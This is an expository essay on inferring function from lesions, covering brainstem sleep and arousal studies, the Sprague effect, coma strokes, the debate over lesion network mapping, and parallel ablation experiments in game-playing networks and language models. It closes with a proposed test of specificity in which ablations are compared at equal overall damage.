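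Stimulating an inhibitory region should have the opposite effect to destroying it. In 1961 Magnes, Moruzzi and Pompeiano found that low-frequency electrical stimulation near the solitary tract produced a slow EEG. Jouvet thought that sleep after stimulation was weak evidence in general. A cat with implanted electrodes may sleep 60 to 70% of the time anyway, so it will often fall asleep soon after a stimulus that did nothing. Experimenters had also induced sleep by stimulating the cortex, the thalamus, the spinal cord and even sensory nerves, which can't all be sleep centres. Since cats still slept after losing the solitary tract area, it can be at most one of several sources of the effect.

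These experiments are strong evidence that the lower brainstem reduces EEG activation, but they do not show that it acts directly on the upper brainstem. Jouvet doubted that it did because he found no slow waves in the midbrain of sleeping cats without a cortex. This is only weak evidence against direct inhibition, since an inhibited region might become quieter without producing slow waves that a large electrode could detect.

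### The parafacial zone

Evidence for a direct connection came in 2014 from the parafacial zone, a part of the medulla near the facial nerve. Many of its neurons release GABA, the brain's main inhibitory messenger. A group at Harvard and Buffalo gave these neurons in mice a receptor that let a designer drug activate them. The drug brought on non-REM sleep even at the start of the night, when mice are normally active, but had no such effect in mice without the receptor. With a receptor that silenced the neurons instead, the drug kept the mice awake longer.

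The group also found that parafacial neurons, in the caudal brainstem, inhibit parabrachial neurons further forward by releasing GABA onto them. Fuller and colleagues had proposed that the arousal route to the cortex starts at these parabrachial neurons. In *Parafacial GABAergic neurone ablation induces behavioural resistance to volatile anaesthetic-induced hypnosis*, Imamura, Wasilczuk and colleagues (2025) list at least seven other wake-promoting regions with connections to the same parafacial neurons, including the locus coeruleus and the lateral hypothalamus. Parafacial neurons may therefore promote sleep through several of these connections, and the parabrachial one need not be the most important.

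The University at Buffalo's *No sedative necessary* (2014) said that activity in the parafacial zone appeared to be "both necessary and sufficient" for deep sleep. The activation experiment supports sufficiency, at least in healthy mice. Evidence for necessity comes from *Differential Role of Pontomedullary Glutamatergic Neuronal Populations in Sleep-Wake Control*, which cites insomnia after silencing the GABA neurons, blocking their transmission, or destroying cell bodies throughout the zone in rats.

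Imamura and colleagues expected the same result when they killed the GABA neurons in mice. They injected a virus that makes only these neurons self-destruct, and gave control mice a virus that just makes the neurons glow. They kept the injections small to avoid the parabrachial nucleus and locus coeruleus, which lie within a millimetre. They excluded mice in which more than half of the neurons survived.

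Eight lesioned mice and 10 controls recovered from surgery for three weeks before their sleep was recorded for 48 hours. The lesioned mice had lost 83% of the neurons, but they spent normal amounts of time awake, in non-REM sleep and in REM sleep. The number and length of their sleep periods were normal too. After six hours of enforced waking, their slow EEG waves increased as much as those of the controls, so their need for sleep seemed to build up normally.

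The lesion did make mice harder to anaesthetise. Imamura and colleagues gave a separate group isoflurane at a dose at which a typical mouse fails to turn upright about half the time. From the first to the fourth week after the injection, lesioned mice turned upright more often than controls. Other lesioned mice recovered faster from a higher dose, taking about 368 seconds to remove a sticker from their snouts, compared with 464 in controls. Their EEG under isoflurane was no different from that of controls, so behaviour and EEG again did not change together.

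### Survivors or recovery

These mice slept normally, which is hard to reconcile with the insomnia that follows silencing. Imamura and colleagues suggest that enough neurons may have survived to maintain normal sleep. Earlier studies used larger injections, which may have affected more of the GABA neurons or spread to cells outside the zone. But the surviving neurons were not enough to keep the mice normally sensitive to isoflurane, and mice with fewer surviving neurons were more resistant to it. If the survivors explain the normal sleep, sleep must need fewer of these neurons than anaesthesia does.

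The other possible explanation is recovery. A designer drug silences neurons within a single recording session, which leaves little time for compensation, whereas the lesioned mice had three weeks. Killing histamine cells likewise affected daily waking less than silencing them for a few hours did. The resistance to isoflurane lasted all four weeks, so nothing had fully compensated for that effect, but other cells could still have compensated for the effect on sleep.

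The experiment can't rule out either explanation, because nobody recorded the mice's sleep in the first three weeks or killed nearly all the neurons. Recovery alone seems the weaker explanation, because destroying cell bodies in the parafacial zone of rats increased their daily waking, even though that lesion was permanent like the new one. The rat lesion also killed neurons that do not release GABA. Neurons of this kind make up about half of those active during sleep in this zone, so perhaps normal sleep depends on both them and the GABA neurons.

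The GABA neurons may also play a smaller role in natural sleep than the activation experiment suggests. Imamura and colleagues cite a study that recorded 125 parafacial neurons and found none that fired mainly during non-REM sleep, so the GABA neurons may not be what normally puts a mouse to sleep, even though activating them can.

### Insomnia after midbrain damage

Lai, Shalita and colleagues (1999), in *Neurotoxic N-methyl-D-aspartate lesion of the ventral midbrain and mesopontine junction*, found that a lesion in the upper brainstem can cause insomnia, which should not happen if the region only promoted waking. They injected a cell-body toxin into the underside of the midbrain and the adjoining pons, on both sides, in eight cats. They recorded each cat for three full days before the injections, then every day for a week afterwards, and then two days a week.

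Six cats developed insomnia, and two of them did not sleep at all on the third day. Two of the six died within a week. In the four that survived, sleep partly returned but never reached its earlier level:

| State | Before the lesion | One month after |
|---|---|---|
| Active waking | 30.6% | 62.3% |
| Deeper non-REM sleep | 46.2% | 23.1% |
| REM sleep | 14.1% | 7.2% |

The other two cats, whose lesions were mostly on one side or in slightly different places, slept a little more than before. All eight cats circled and climbed restlessly, so restlessness alone didn't cause the insomnia. Hunger could have contributed at first, because seven of the cats stopped eating and drinking and the researchers had to force-feed them. But the surviving cats had regained their weight by the third week, and one insomniac cat, followed for four months, still spent 55% of its time in active waking, compared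 with 32% before the lesion.

Earlier burns in the same ventral region had left cats and monkeys comatose. Lai and colleagues suggest that the burns also cut axons descending from the posterior hypothalamus, which their toxin would have spared. Denoyer and colleagues also used a cell-body toxin on the midbrain, but it increased waking only briefly. Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to Denoyer's lesions also destroying the upper (dorsal) part of the midbrain reticular formation, which promotes waking. If so, the effects of losing the two parts may have roughly cancelled out.

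The lesions killed more than 80% of the dopamine neurons in the ventral midbrain, but their loss probably did not cause the insomnia. Silencing dopamine neurons there reduces waking in mice, and Lai and colleagues cite studies in which toxins aimed at dopamine neurons either left sleep unchanged or temporarily increased it. The loss of GABA neurons in the same area is a plausible alternative cause, although the experiment did not identify which cells were responsible.

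By the textbook reasoning, the ventral midbrain must inhibit the waking region too. The rostral brainstem would then contain both a waking region and a region that opposes it, one above the other. A lesion's position along the rostral-caudal axis would no longer predict its effect. The lower brainstem may still promote sleep, but a map with one waking region and one sleep region is too simple.

### The Sprague effect

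A second lesion sometimes reverses the deficit from a first. James Sprague described the best-known case in 1966. He removed a large area at the back of the cortex on one side of a cat's brain, and the cat stopped responding to objects in the opposite half of its visual field. He then removed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the gaze, on the other side. The cat started to notice objects in the neglected half again, although *Effect of Eye Patching in Rehabilitation of Hemispatial Neglect* notes that the recovery was only partial.

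The second operation showed that cats don't need the visual cortex to respond to that half of the world, although a physiologist who had seen only the first operation would have concluded that they do. Sprague proposed that the colliculus on the side of the cortical damage could still guide the cat, but the opposite colliculus was inhibiting it. Removing the source of the inhibition let it work again.

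Cutting the commissure, the bundle of fibres between the two colliculi, had the same effect as removing the colliculus. *On the Application of Developmental Cognitive Neuroscience in Educational Environments* traces the imbalance chiefly to fibres from the substantia nigra, another midbrain structure, that cross within this bundle. If so, removing the colliculus may have helped because it also damaged fibres passing through it, and the colliculus itself may have inhibited nothing. Even a dramatic reversal can therefore leave it uncertain where the inhibition came from.

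*Paradoxical lesions, plasticity and active inference* reports that later experiments have repeated the effect in cats and rats, with the lesions in either order. It also describes a patient who ignored the left side of space after damage to the right parietal lobe and recovered after a second lesion in the left frontal lobe. *Seeing without a Scene* explains such cases by rivalry between the hemispheres, in which damage to one hemisphere releases the other from inhibition, and the intact hemisphere then suppresses the damaged one even more.

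If the two sides inhibit each other, weakening both equally should restore the balance. *A frontal transcallosal inhibition loop mediates interhemispheric balance in visuospatial processing* reports that, in rodents, suppressing a frontal area on both sides removed the visual bias seen when only one side was damaged or inactive. The study concludes that the bias came from the imbalance between the sides, not the amount of activity in either, but allows that other regions may have compensated.

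The same reasoning can test whether the upper and lower brainstem compete equally for control of the forebrain. If they did, disconnecting both should leave the forebrain roughly balanced between waking and sleep. Bremer's midbrain cut disconnects both, but the EEG is slow for days. In that period, the forebrain seems to need input from the upper brainstem to stay awake, while the lower brainstem only reduces the effect of that input. This is evidence against equal competition, but it fits both direct inhibition and an indirect route.

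### A network in which a second cut restores play

The Sprague effect can occur without healing, new growth or any other process unique to living tissue. Fakhar and Hilgetag found one in their network that played Space Invaders. They used an evolutionary algorithm to set the network's wiring and weights, then kept both fixed during the lesion experiments. The network had 12 inputs describing two successive frames of the game, six outputs for the possible actions and one other neuron, joined by 51 connections.

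The intact network scored 337 on average. Random play scored 148, and a human player scores about 1,652, so the network had learned something but played badly. Its score fell to 175 when Fakhar and Hilgetag gave it random inputs, and to 129 when they shuffled its weights. For each lesion, they ran 512 trials of 16 games.

Deleting either of two input neurons seriously impaired the network's play. Neuron 0 was puzzling because the network could play well without it but not without its connection to itself. When Fakhar and Hilgetag cut both this self-connection and the connection to neuron 0 from input neuron −4, the network played well again. Cutting that input connection alone had no effect.

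Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". The network takes whichever action has the most active output, so it plays properly only when neuron 0 stays quieter than outputs such as neuron 4, one of the actions it chooses most often. The results then follow in four steps:

1. Input −4 strongly excites neuron 0, but neuron 0 inhibits itself through its self-connection. Neuron 4, which gets its drive from a different input, wins and the network acts.
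2. Cutting the self-connection removes the brake. Input −4 tends to be high when neuron 4's own input is low, so neuron 0 wins as neuron 4 weakens. The cannon stops responding and the score collapses.
3. Cutting the connection from input −4 as well removes the excitation that the brake was holding back. Neuron 0 stays quiet and play recovers.
4. Deleting neuron 0 removes the excitation and the brake together, so it does no harm.

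Some invented numbers show the logic. Let neuron 4's activity be 3, and let input −4 add 5 to neuron 0 while the self-connection subtracts 4:

| Damage | Activity of neuron 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 − 4 = 1 | Plays |
| Self-connection cut | 5 | Freezes |
| Input connection cut | 0 | Plays |
| Both connections cut | 0 | Plays |
| Neuron 0 deleted | None | Plays |

The self-connection is inhibitory, and it helps play only by suppressing an output that would otherwise interfere. A researcher who saw only that cutting it harms play might wrongly conclude that it drives good play. Fakhar and Hilgetag point out that this is wasteful, because evolution could have removed the interfering input but added an inhibitory connection instead. A part can therefore be important solely because it corrects a fault elsewhere in the same system.

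The sign of an effect also depended on the method. When Fakhar and Hilgetag deleted neurons one at a time, the score improved after the loss of neuron 4 or input −5, which suggests that these hinder play. When they averaged over many combinations of deletions to obtain Shapley values, the main hindrance was input −4. Input −4 does harm only when the self-connection is missing, so deleting input −4 alone cannot reveal that harm.

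### Attention heads that lower the right answer's score

Language models also have parts whose removal improves the measured answer. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the right name in a two-name sentence, as the name movers do, but lower its score. They called these heads "negative name movers". Ablating them raises the right name's score relative to the other name's.

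These two heads can't inhibit the name movers, because they are in the same layer as the last name mover or a later one, and information in a transformer passes only from earlier layers to later ones. The two kinds of head add opposite amounts to the same running sum. This is the competition described above, in which removing one part strengthens the other's influence on the result without changing its activity. Inhibition can't be ruled out this way in a brain, because its regions usually connect in both directions.

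Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads stop the model from being too confident. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct word. Suppose a model must choose between two names and is right 80% of the time. If it always gives its choice a probability of 0.99, the penalty is 0.01 when it is right and 4.61 when it is wrong, which averages 0.93. If a negative head lowers that probability to 0.8, the penalties are 0.22 and 1.61, and the average falls to 0.50. But on test sentences where the model is always right, the head only raises the penalty, from 0.01 to 0.22. Ablating the head would appear to improve the model, even though the head lowers the average penalty across the full range of text.

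The 2026 measurements by Ahmad and colleagues suggest that this kind of opposition is common. Its strength varies, as it did for the suppressing heads in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, so the benefit of removing one head depends on which others remain. The sign of an ablation's effect can also depend on the measure. For example, ablating Xu's five heads in OLMoE changed accuracy and the gap between the names' scores in opposite directions.

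### From a sign to a mechanism

An increase in waking after a lesion shows that the damage, on balance, promoted waking with the rest of the brain as it was. If the experimenter has excluded side effects such as irritation, cold and damage to passing fibres, the increase also shows that the lost cells had been reducing waking on balance. The midpontine cats, together with the cooling and thiopentone experiments, justify this second conclusion for the lower brainstem as a whole.

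The claim that one part inhibits another needs evidence about the connection between them. Such evidence exists for the parafacial neurons, which release GABA onto parabrachial cells. Yet mice slept normally three weeks after losing most of these neurons. The caudal brainstem contains cells that inhibit a waking region further forward, but that does not mean their loss explains the insomnia of Batini's cats, whose cut disconnected everything behind the middle of the pons.

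## General support versus a specific role

Damage to the upper brainstem can cause a coma, in which a person cannot speak, form memories or recognise a face. The upper brainstem provides something that the parts of the brain responsible for those functions need in order to work. The heart provides this kind of general support too. People lose consciousness within seconds when it stops, although it does not produce language.

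A part has an enabling role in a function if it maintains a condition that the function needs. It has a specific role if it carries out one of the operations that make up the function. The same part can have an enabling role in one function and a specific role in another. For example, the upper brainstem may have a specific role in waking, by helping to determine when an animal wakes, and only an enabling role in speech.

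A simple model shows how the two kinds of damage differ:

*score on a task = g × s*

Suppose the score on a task is *g* × *s*, where *g* is the general support that every task needs, which is 1 in a healthy brain, and *s* is what the parts specific to that task contribute. If *s* is 10 for speech and 5 for memory, damage that cuts *g* to 0.4 lowers the scores to 4 and 2, a loss of 60% in each. If damage instead cuts the *s* for speech to 4, speech falls to 4 and memory stays at 5.

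When *g* fell to 0.4 in the model, speech lost 6 points and memory only 3, so a researcher who compared points instead of percentages might wrongly think that the damage was specific to speech. If *g* falls to 0, every score is 0 whatever the values of *s*. A lesion that causes coma therefore hides any specific roles that the lost tissue had.

Such a lesion shows that the damaged region enables speech, memory and vision and contributes to waking, but not whether it controls waking or just makes it possible. Selective lesions with milder effects can provide more evidence about control. The mice that lost glutamate cells in the deep midbrain, for instance, were awake for a normal amount of time each day but woke slowly when an experimenter stimulated one input.

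### Many functions for the same reticular cells

Recordings from single cells give some idea of the specific roles that coma would hide. Siegel (1979), in *Behavioral Functions of the Reticular Formation*, reviewed three decades of such recordings, mostly from cats. He concentrated on the core of the reticular formation near the midline and left out the raphe nuclei and the locus coeruleus. Different groups of researchers had credited the cells there with very different functions, and each group tended to find its own function in a large share of them:

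| Function or stimulus | Region and animal | Share of recorded cells |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Midbrain, cats | 88% |
| Habituation (a shrinking response to a repeated stimulus) | Midbrain, cats | 75% |
| Expecting a reward | Midbrain, rats | 100% |
| Fear | Midbrain, rats | 85% |
| REM sleep | Pons, cats | 100% |
| Eye movements | Pons, monkeys | 92% |
| Specific movements of the head and body | Pons, cats | 91% |

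The four midbrain figures alone add up to 348%, so the functions cannot each have their own cells. The functions did not occupy separate levels of the brainstem either, and differences between electrodes did not explain the results. Siegel concluded that the groups had recorded from the same cells and described them differently.

He proposed that most of these cells help to excite particular groups of muscles. He and Dennis McGinty had recorded from 35 cells in the pons of freely moving cats, and 32 of them fired with a specific movement. Twenty-one fired with movements of the head or neck, and others with movements of the ears, face, tongue, shoulder blade or forepaw. A cell might fire when the cat turned its head to the right, or when it moved its tongue out and to the left, but not during other movements of the same part.

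If the cells fire with movement, that would explain how the same cells could seem to signal both fear and the expectation of reward, since a frightened cat and a hungry one both tense their muscles. It would also explain some of the responses to pain, because an animal in pain tries to escape. Most experimenters had paralysed their animals or held their heads still, so they could not see the movements that went with the firing.

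Restraint probably also made some cells in the pons look specialised for REM sleep. Allan Hobson, Robert McCarley and their colleagues found that these cells fired far more in REM sleep than in waking, and considered them the best candidates for generating REM sleep. They recorded from cats accustomed to head restraint. Siegel recorded cells in the same region in freely moving cats, and all of them fired faster during particular waking movements than they did on average in REM sleep. When he restrained the cats, the cells fired less in waking, which made them look selective for REM sleep.

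The proposal has an obvious weakness. Siegel was studying movement, which may have made him more likely to find it. As a precaution, he and McGinty removed whatever sensation a cell responded to by numbing the skin, plugging the ears, darkening the box or holding the head still, and the firing still followed muscle activity. Cats rewarded when a cell fired faster also soon learned to repeat the movement associated with that cell. But 35 cells is a small sample, and the electrodes were more likely to record from large ones. Siegel acknowledged that smaller cells might organise more complex behaviour.

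Siegel's review also cites evidence that waking does not depend simply on the overall amount of reticular activity. In one study, activity in the midbrain reticular formation was no lower under surgical anaesthesia than in ordinary non-REM sleep. The amount of activity therefore cannot explain why touch wakes a sleeping cat but not an anaesthetised one.

Siegel saw the same problem in lesion studies. Lesions in overlapping parts of the reticular formation had abolished REM sleep or arousal, paralysed eye movements, reduced pain and changed emotional behaviour. He thought the result depended mainly on the technique and on what the experimenters chose to observe. A physiologist who measures only sleep after a reticular lesion will describe the lost tissue in terms of sleep, even if many of its cells controlled head movement.

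### Coma-causing strokes in patients

Studies of patients can compare lesions that cause coma with nearby lesions that do not. Parvizi and Damasio (2003), in *Neuroanatomical correlates of brainstem coma*, examined scans of 47 patients with brainstem strokes, 9 of whom had been comatose. They traced each stroke onto images of one reference brainstem and looked for the area that the coma-causing strokes shared.

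That area lay in the upper pons and included the front of the raphe, the locus coeruleus, the parabrachial nucleus, the nucleus pontis oralis, the laterodorsal tegmental nucleus, and the white matter between them. In four of the nine patients, the damage to the tegmentum was confined to the pons, so coma in humans does not require midbrain damage.

Of the 38 patients who were not comatose, 29 had no damage to the tegmentum and the other nine had only a very small lesion on one side of it. Seven of the nine comatose patients had damage on both sides. The groups therefore differed in both how much of the tegmentum was damaged and where the damage was, and the study cannot fully separate the effects of size and location.

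In 2016, David Fischer, Michael Fox and colleagues more formally compared 12 brainstem lesions that caused coma with 24 that did not. They tested each point in the brainstem for a difference between the groups and found one at the small site mentioned earlier, beside the parabrachial nucleus. Ten of the 12 coma-causing lesions involved this site, but only one of the other 24 did, according to Neuroscience News' *Insight Into the ‘Seat of Human Consciousness’*. The association is strong, but two patients became comatose without damage to the site and one had damage there without coma.

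Strokes follow the arteries, so a spot they often damage will appear in a simple overlap map whether or not it has anything to do with coma. Researchers can check for this with the control group, since such a spot should appear equally often in patients who stayed conscious, and this site did not.

However, the comparison links coma to damage in a specific location without showing that the location's function is specific to arousal. Damage to a building's main power cable would also stand out in a comparison between faults that darken every room and faults that darken only one, even though the cable powers more than the lights. Four of Parvizi and Damasio's comatose patients also developed a fatally high temperature without any infection, and their lesions overlapped most in the core of the pontine tegmentum. The damage that caused coma may therefore have disrupted temperature control too.

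Coma can also result from a combination of smaller injuries. *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury* cites scans of comatose patients with severe head injuries, whose recovery was related to which combination of arousal nuclei had tiny bleeds.

### Lesion network mapping

Lesions in quite different places can cause the same symptom. Lesion network mapping, which Aaron Boes, Fox and colleagues introduced in 2015, tries to explain this by looking for a network to which all the lesions connect. It uses a reference connectome, a map of which regions' activity rises and falls together in healthy people. The usual procedure has four steps:

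1. Mark the location of one patient's lesion on a standard brain.
2. Look up which regions' activity correlates with activity at that location in the reference connectome.
3. Repeat this for every patient with the symptom.
4. Keep the regions that connect to most of the lesions, for example to at least 75% of them.

*Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem* applied the method to lesions of the cortex. Sixteen had caused prolonged loss of consciousness, 91 a brief loss and 64 none. No single cortical location was associated with loss of consciousness, but the lesions that caused it tended to lie in regions whose activity falls when activity in the dorsal brainstem rises. The brainstem site linked to coma had been chosen in advance, and a search of the whole brain also identified the dorsal brainstem.

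In January 2026, Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues argued that the method has a mathematical flaw. According to VU Amsterdam's *Fundamental concerns about widely used method for mapping brain disorders* (2026), they examined more than 200 studies and found nearly identical networks for very different disorders. In their view, the networks look alike because every study takes its connections from much the same map of the healthy brain, so the averages tend towards the general properties of that map.

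Suppose activity in each of four brain regions, A, B, C and D, correlates at 0.5 with activity in a well-connected hub and at 0.1 with activity in the other three. One condition follows lesions in A and B, and another follows lesions in C and D. For both conditions, the lesioned regions have an average correlation of 0.5 with the hub and no more than 0.1 with any other undamaged region. Lesion network mapping would therefore assign both conditions to the hub, although their lesions share no location.

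Van den Heuvel's team found that lesions placed at random across the brain gave essentially the same map as real ones. The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* reports that the networks for psychosis, smoking addiction, migraine, insomnia and vertigo all included the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the frontal cortex.

In their research on coma, Fischer and colleagues looked up their brainstem site in a connectome from healthy people and found that it was connected to the front of the insula and part of the anterior cingulate cortex. These are two of the regions that keep recurring, so the connectome result by itself is weak evidence that they have a specific role in consciousness. But the study also found that the link between the two regions was disrupted in patients with disorders of consciousness, more than other networks were.

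Users of the method replied that they already knew about the overlap and corrected for it. Boes said that his group compares each condition with well-matched controls, which should share the general pattern, and tests whether the maps predict symptoms in new patients. *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026) reports that Shan Siddiqi and Fox reanalysed their own data and concluded that their maps were specific to particular conditions. Fox conceded that they had never published clear instructions for the necessary tests. Van den Heuvel doubts that more testing can fix a method that derives every network from a single connectome.

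Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, tested the criticism on 333 lesions from ten conditions. They moved each lesion to a random place, keeping its size and shape, then made a new map, and repeated this 10,000 times. A region counted only if the real lesions connected to it more consistently than the moved ones did. In the example above, the hub would fail this test, because lesions moved among the four regions would give it the same 0.5.

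The maps for visual deficits, amnesia and stuttering survived, and the regions in them made sense. Visual deficits, for example, mapped to the visual cortex and the part of the thalamus that supplies it. Nothing survived for migraine, for a mixture of lesions from all ten conditions, or for artificial lesions. The migraine result may partly reflect the small sample of 11 lesions.

The researchers also compared two related symptoms, unawareness of one's own paralysis and unawareness of one's own blindness. They estimated what the two symptoms' maps shared and removed it from each. The shared part included a region involved in awareness of the body. What remained fell mostly in the motor system for paralysis and in the visual system for blindness. This match between remainder and symptom is better evidence than the difference between the remainders. The difference alone would prove little,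 because removing a shared part makes any two maps less alike.

These results suggest that the method can find specific networks when the comparison is good enough, and that many maps published without such a comparison are unreliable. The cortical study of consciousness had a fairly good comparison, because it included lesions that spared consciousness. It used the same connectome for all groups, so a pattern that comes only from the connectome should largely cancel out.

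### Transistors and games

In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied lesion methods to a simulated microprocessor, whose workings engineers fully understand. They disabled each transistor in turn and checked which video games the processor could still start. Fakhar and Hilgetag recount that disabling some transistors stopped one game but not the others, which made those transistors seem specific to that game.

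Jonas and Kording called this conclusion "grossly misleading" because no transistor is specific to a game. Each performs a simple operation that many programs can use. Suppose a transistor helps carry a digit when the processor adds two large numbers, and only one of the games does such an addition while starting. Disabling that transistor will stop only that game.

This error differs from the one Siegel described. His predecessors each tested one kind of behaviour, so they never saw that the same cells were active in others. Jonas and Kording tested several behaviours, and the transistors in question each affected only one of them. It would still be a mistake to define a transistor's role by that behaviour, because a wider range of programs would have shown that it serves many.

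### Lesions in multilingual language models

Language models also contain parts that all their abilities seem to depend on. Removing a few unusually large activations, or sometimes a single weight, can ruin a model's output altogether. A researcher who removed such a weight and tested the model only on French grammar would find a severe deficit, and might wrongly conclude that the weight was specific to French grammar.

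Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) faced a less extreme form of this problem in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*. They wanted to know which parts of a language model make its activity resemble that of a human brain. They used brain scans of 112 native speakers of English, Chinese or French, who had each listened to about 100 minutes of *The Little Prince* in their own language. They ran the same text through six models of 7 to 14 billion weights each.

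For each small patch of the cortex, the researchers fitted a formula that predicted its activity from the activations in a model's last layer. They measured the correlation between predicted and actual activity on parts of the recording they had not used to fit the formula. A higher correlation means the model's activations carry more of the information needed to predict the brain's activity.

To choose which weights to damage, the researchers trained each model further on each of three languages and estimated how much every weight mattered. Weights that mattered for all three languages formed the "core", and others mattered mainly for one language. The researchers set the most important 1% of the core to zero, spreading the damage across all layers. In separate copies, they did the same to the weights for each language. In another copy, they set randomly chosen weights to zero.

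The core lesion reduced the correlation with brain activity by 60.32% on average across the whole brain. It also made the grammatical structure of a sentence much harder to work out from the models' activity. The researchers concluded that a small shared core is necessary for the models' resemblance to the brain.

But the core lesion also nearly destroyed Qwen2.5-7B, the only model with a reported prediction error. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, and a perplexity of 7 is like choosing among seven equally likely tokens. The lesion raised it from 6.75 to 3,792,672.75. The model's vocabulary has only about 150,000 tokens, so giving them all the same probability would have produced a perplexity of about 150,000, far lower than the lesioned model's.

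A model in this state might fail to predict brain activity because its activations have become meaningless. Cui, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this general degradation could explain part of the result. They give two reasons to think it isn't the whole explanation, but accept that these are not conclusive.

Their first reason is that the random lesion controls for the number of weights removed but not for the amount of damage. Many weights in a large model matter little, so the model can keep working after losing a random set but fail after losing an equally large set of important ones. The comparison shows that the core weights are important, but they were chosen for their importance.

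The second reason is that the loss was greatest in the brain's language areas. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the intact models predicted those areas best, and the same proportional loss produces a larger drop where the correlation starts higher. If a lesion cut every correlation by 60%, a correlation of 0.20 would fall by 0.12 and one of 0.05 by only 0.03. The loss would then be greatest in the language areas even though the damage was general.

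The lesions aimed at one language give better evidence. They left the models working, and in the model shown as an example, each lesion did the most harm to predictions for native speakers of the matching language. If the lesions only caused general degradation, an English lesion and a Chinese lesion should affect the same listeners most. The separation was incomplete, since the English and French lesions each affected predictions for speakers of both languages more than for Chinese speakers. This fits the closer relationship between English and French.

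### A test at equal damage

The researchers propose that later studies vary the size of the lesion and compare lesions that remove different weights but do equal harm to the model's general performance. Together, these proposals suggest that ablation studies in general could test for specificity by checking whether the ablation impairs the target task more than matched tasks when overall damage is equal.

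Matched tasks should resemble the target in format and difficulty, and the intact network should do about equally well on them. For the comparison ablation, the researcher can remove random parts, increasing their number until the error on ordinary text has risen as much as it did after the ablation under study. If *D* is the drop in a task's score, the result is:

*specificity = (D on target − D on matched tasks) after the chosen ablation − (the same difference) after the comparison ablation*

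Suppose the chosen ablation lowers accuracy by 30 points on the target task and by 10 on the matched tasks, a difference of 20. If random damage of equal severity lowers them by 25 and 10 points, a difference of 15, the specificity is 20 − 15 = 5 points. The other 15 points arise because the target task is easier to disrupt. A researcher should repeat the random ablation many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference of at least 20 points.

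The damage also has to be mild enough to affect some tasks more than others. At a perplexity of nearly four million, every task is likely to be at its lowest possible score, and the formula will give a specificity near zero whatever the ablated part does. Coma causes the same problem in animal studies. Researchers in both fields need smaller lesions or partial silencing that causes a deficit without abolishing all performance.

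A double dissociation helps distinguish a specific role from general support, because each lesion acts as a comparison for the other. But it doesn't ensure that the two lesions do equal overall damage.

Passing the test doesn't show what the part does. The transistor in the earlier example would pass, because disabling it stops one game and leaves the others intact. Testing more tasks reduces the risk of mistaking the transistor for a part specific to that game, but cannot remove it, since an untested task might need the same addition. A part that only relays information to the target task would also pass.

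Failing the test is also ambiguous. A part whose loss impairs every task equally may provide steady support, like a power supply, or it may perform a specific operation that all the tasks use, like addition in the microprocessor. Mean ablation can often distinguish these roles in a neural network, because it preserves a steady signal but removes the part's response to each input. The upper brainstem seems to provide mainly steady support for EEG activation, since electrical stimulation of the basal forebrain can restore that activation after a midbrain cut.

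## Experiments that can separate the rival explanations

Researchers can test whether a deficit is specific by comparing ablations that do equal overall damage. Testing the other premises of the lesion argument requires different experiments, most of which add a second intervention whose result should depend on which rival explanation is correct.

### Silencing for minutes and damage that lasts

Reversible silencing lets an experimenter test an animal before its brain has had time to compensate, but it assumes that the drug silences the region. Pentobarbital, which acts on GABA receptors, seems to violate that assumption in the caudal midbrain tegmentum, where it causes coma although lidocaine, tetrodotoxin and permanent damage do not.

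Baron and Devor (2023), in *From molecule to oblivion*, explain the mismatch by proposing that the region contains "effector" neurons, which can shut down waking, and inhibitory neurons that normally hold them back. Pentobarbital silences the inhibitory neurons, so the effector neurons start to fire and, through their axons, suppress the cortex and spinal cord. Lidocaine silences both kinds of neuron, so the effector neurons stay quiet. Exciting the effector neurons with a designer drug induces anaesthesia, as the model predicts.

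Killing the region's cells made rats sleep less and raised the dose of pentobarbital needed to abolish their reflex of turning upright to a nearly lethal level. On its own, the coma produced by pentobarbital in this region would suggest that the region keeps animals awake, but the lesions suggest that it helps to bring on sleep and anaesthesia. *Loss-of-consciousness* (Ibraheem, Vaso and colleagues, 2025) still describes it as a key target of anaesthetics that act through GABA. One weakness is that another laboratory reproduced the coma with barbiturates such as pentobarbital but not with propofol, which Baron and Devor had also found effective.

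Sudden silencing can mislead even when the drug acts as intended. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, 2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Rats can still do this after losing the motor cortex if they are first tested 5 to 10 days after surgery. But when Otchy and colleagues silenced a much smaller part of the motor cortex with muscimol, all five rats performed badly. One of the five later lost its motor cortex permanently and performed normally ten days after that. Stimulating the motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill, so the cause seemed to be a sudden change in the signals leaving the cortex.

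The team traced this kind of effect in zebra finches. A brain area called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, which controls the timing of the bird's song. Finches sang normally two days after permanent damage to Nif, but those given muscimol there sang like birds that had lost HVC. An injection just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug injected into Nif had probably not leaked into HVC.

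Otchy and colleagues then destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. HVC's activity fell sharply and recovered over the next few hours. The song was back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of HVC activity during song was back to normal by the third. Birds that lost more of Nif had a larger disturbance in HVC, but the analysis covered only four birds. Neither the rats nor the first group of finches had practised between the damage and the test, so relearning could not explain their recovery. The most likely explanation is that HVC could always produce the song but needed time to adjust to losing its usual input.

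These results make it harder to infer necessity from sudden silencing alone. Guo, Graves and colleagues (2015), in *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement*, suddenly inhibited the cortex of mice trained to reach for a food pellet. The mice froze or failed to start, and the researchers concluded that cortical activity is necessary for the skill. They may be right, but the finch results show how sudden silencing could have a similar effect even if cortical activity were not necessary.

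The thalamus is a similar case in arousal research. *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits* reports that inactivating the thalamus makes cortical activity collapse rapidly and completely, whereas Fuller's rats had a largely normal EEG after ibotenic acid destroyed most of the thalamus. The same doubt applies to Khanday's finding that animals fell asleep when researchers silenced certain parabrachial neurons, because this may have deprived the basal forebrain of input it could eventually have done without.

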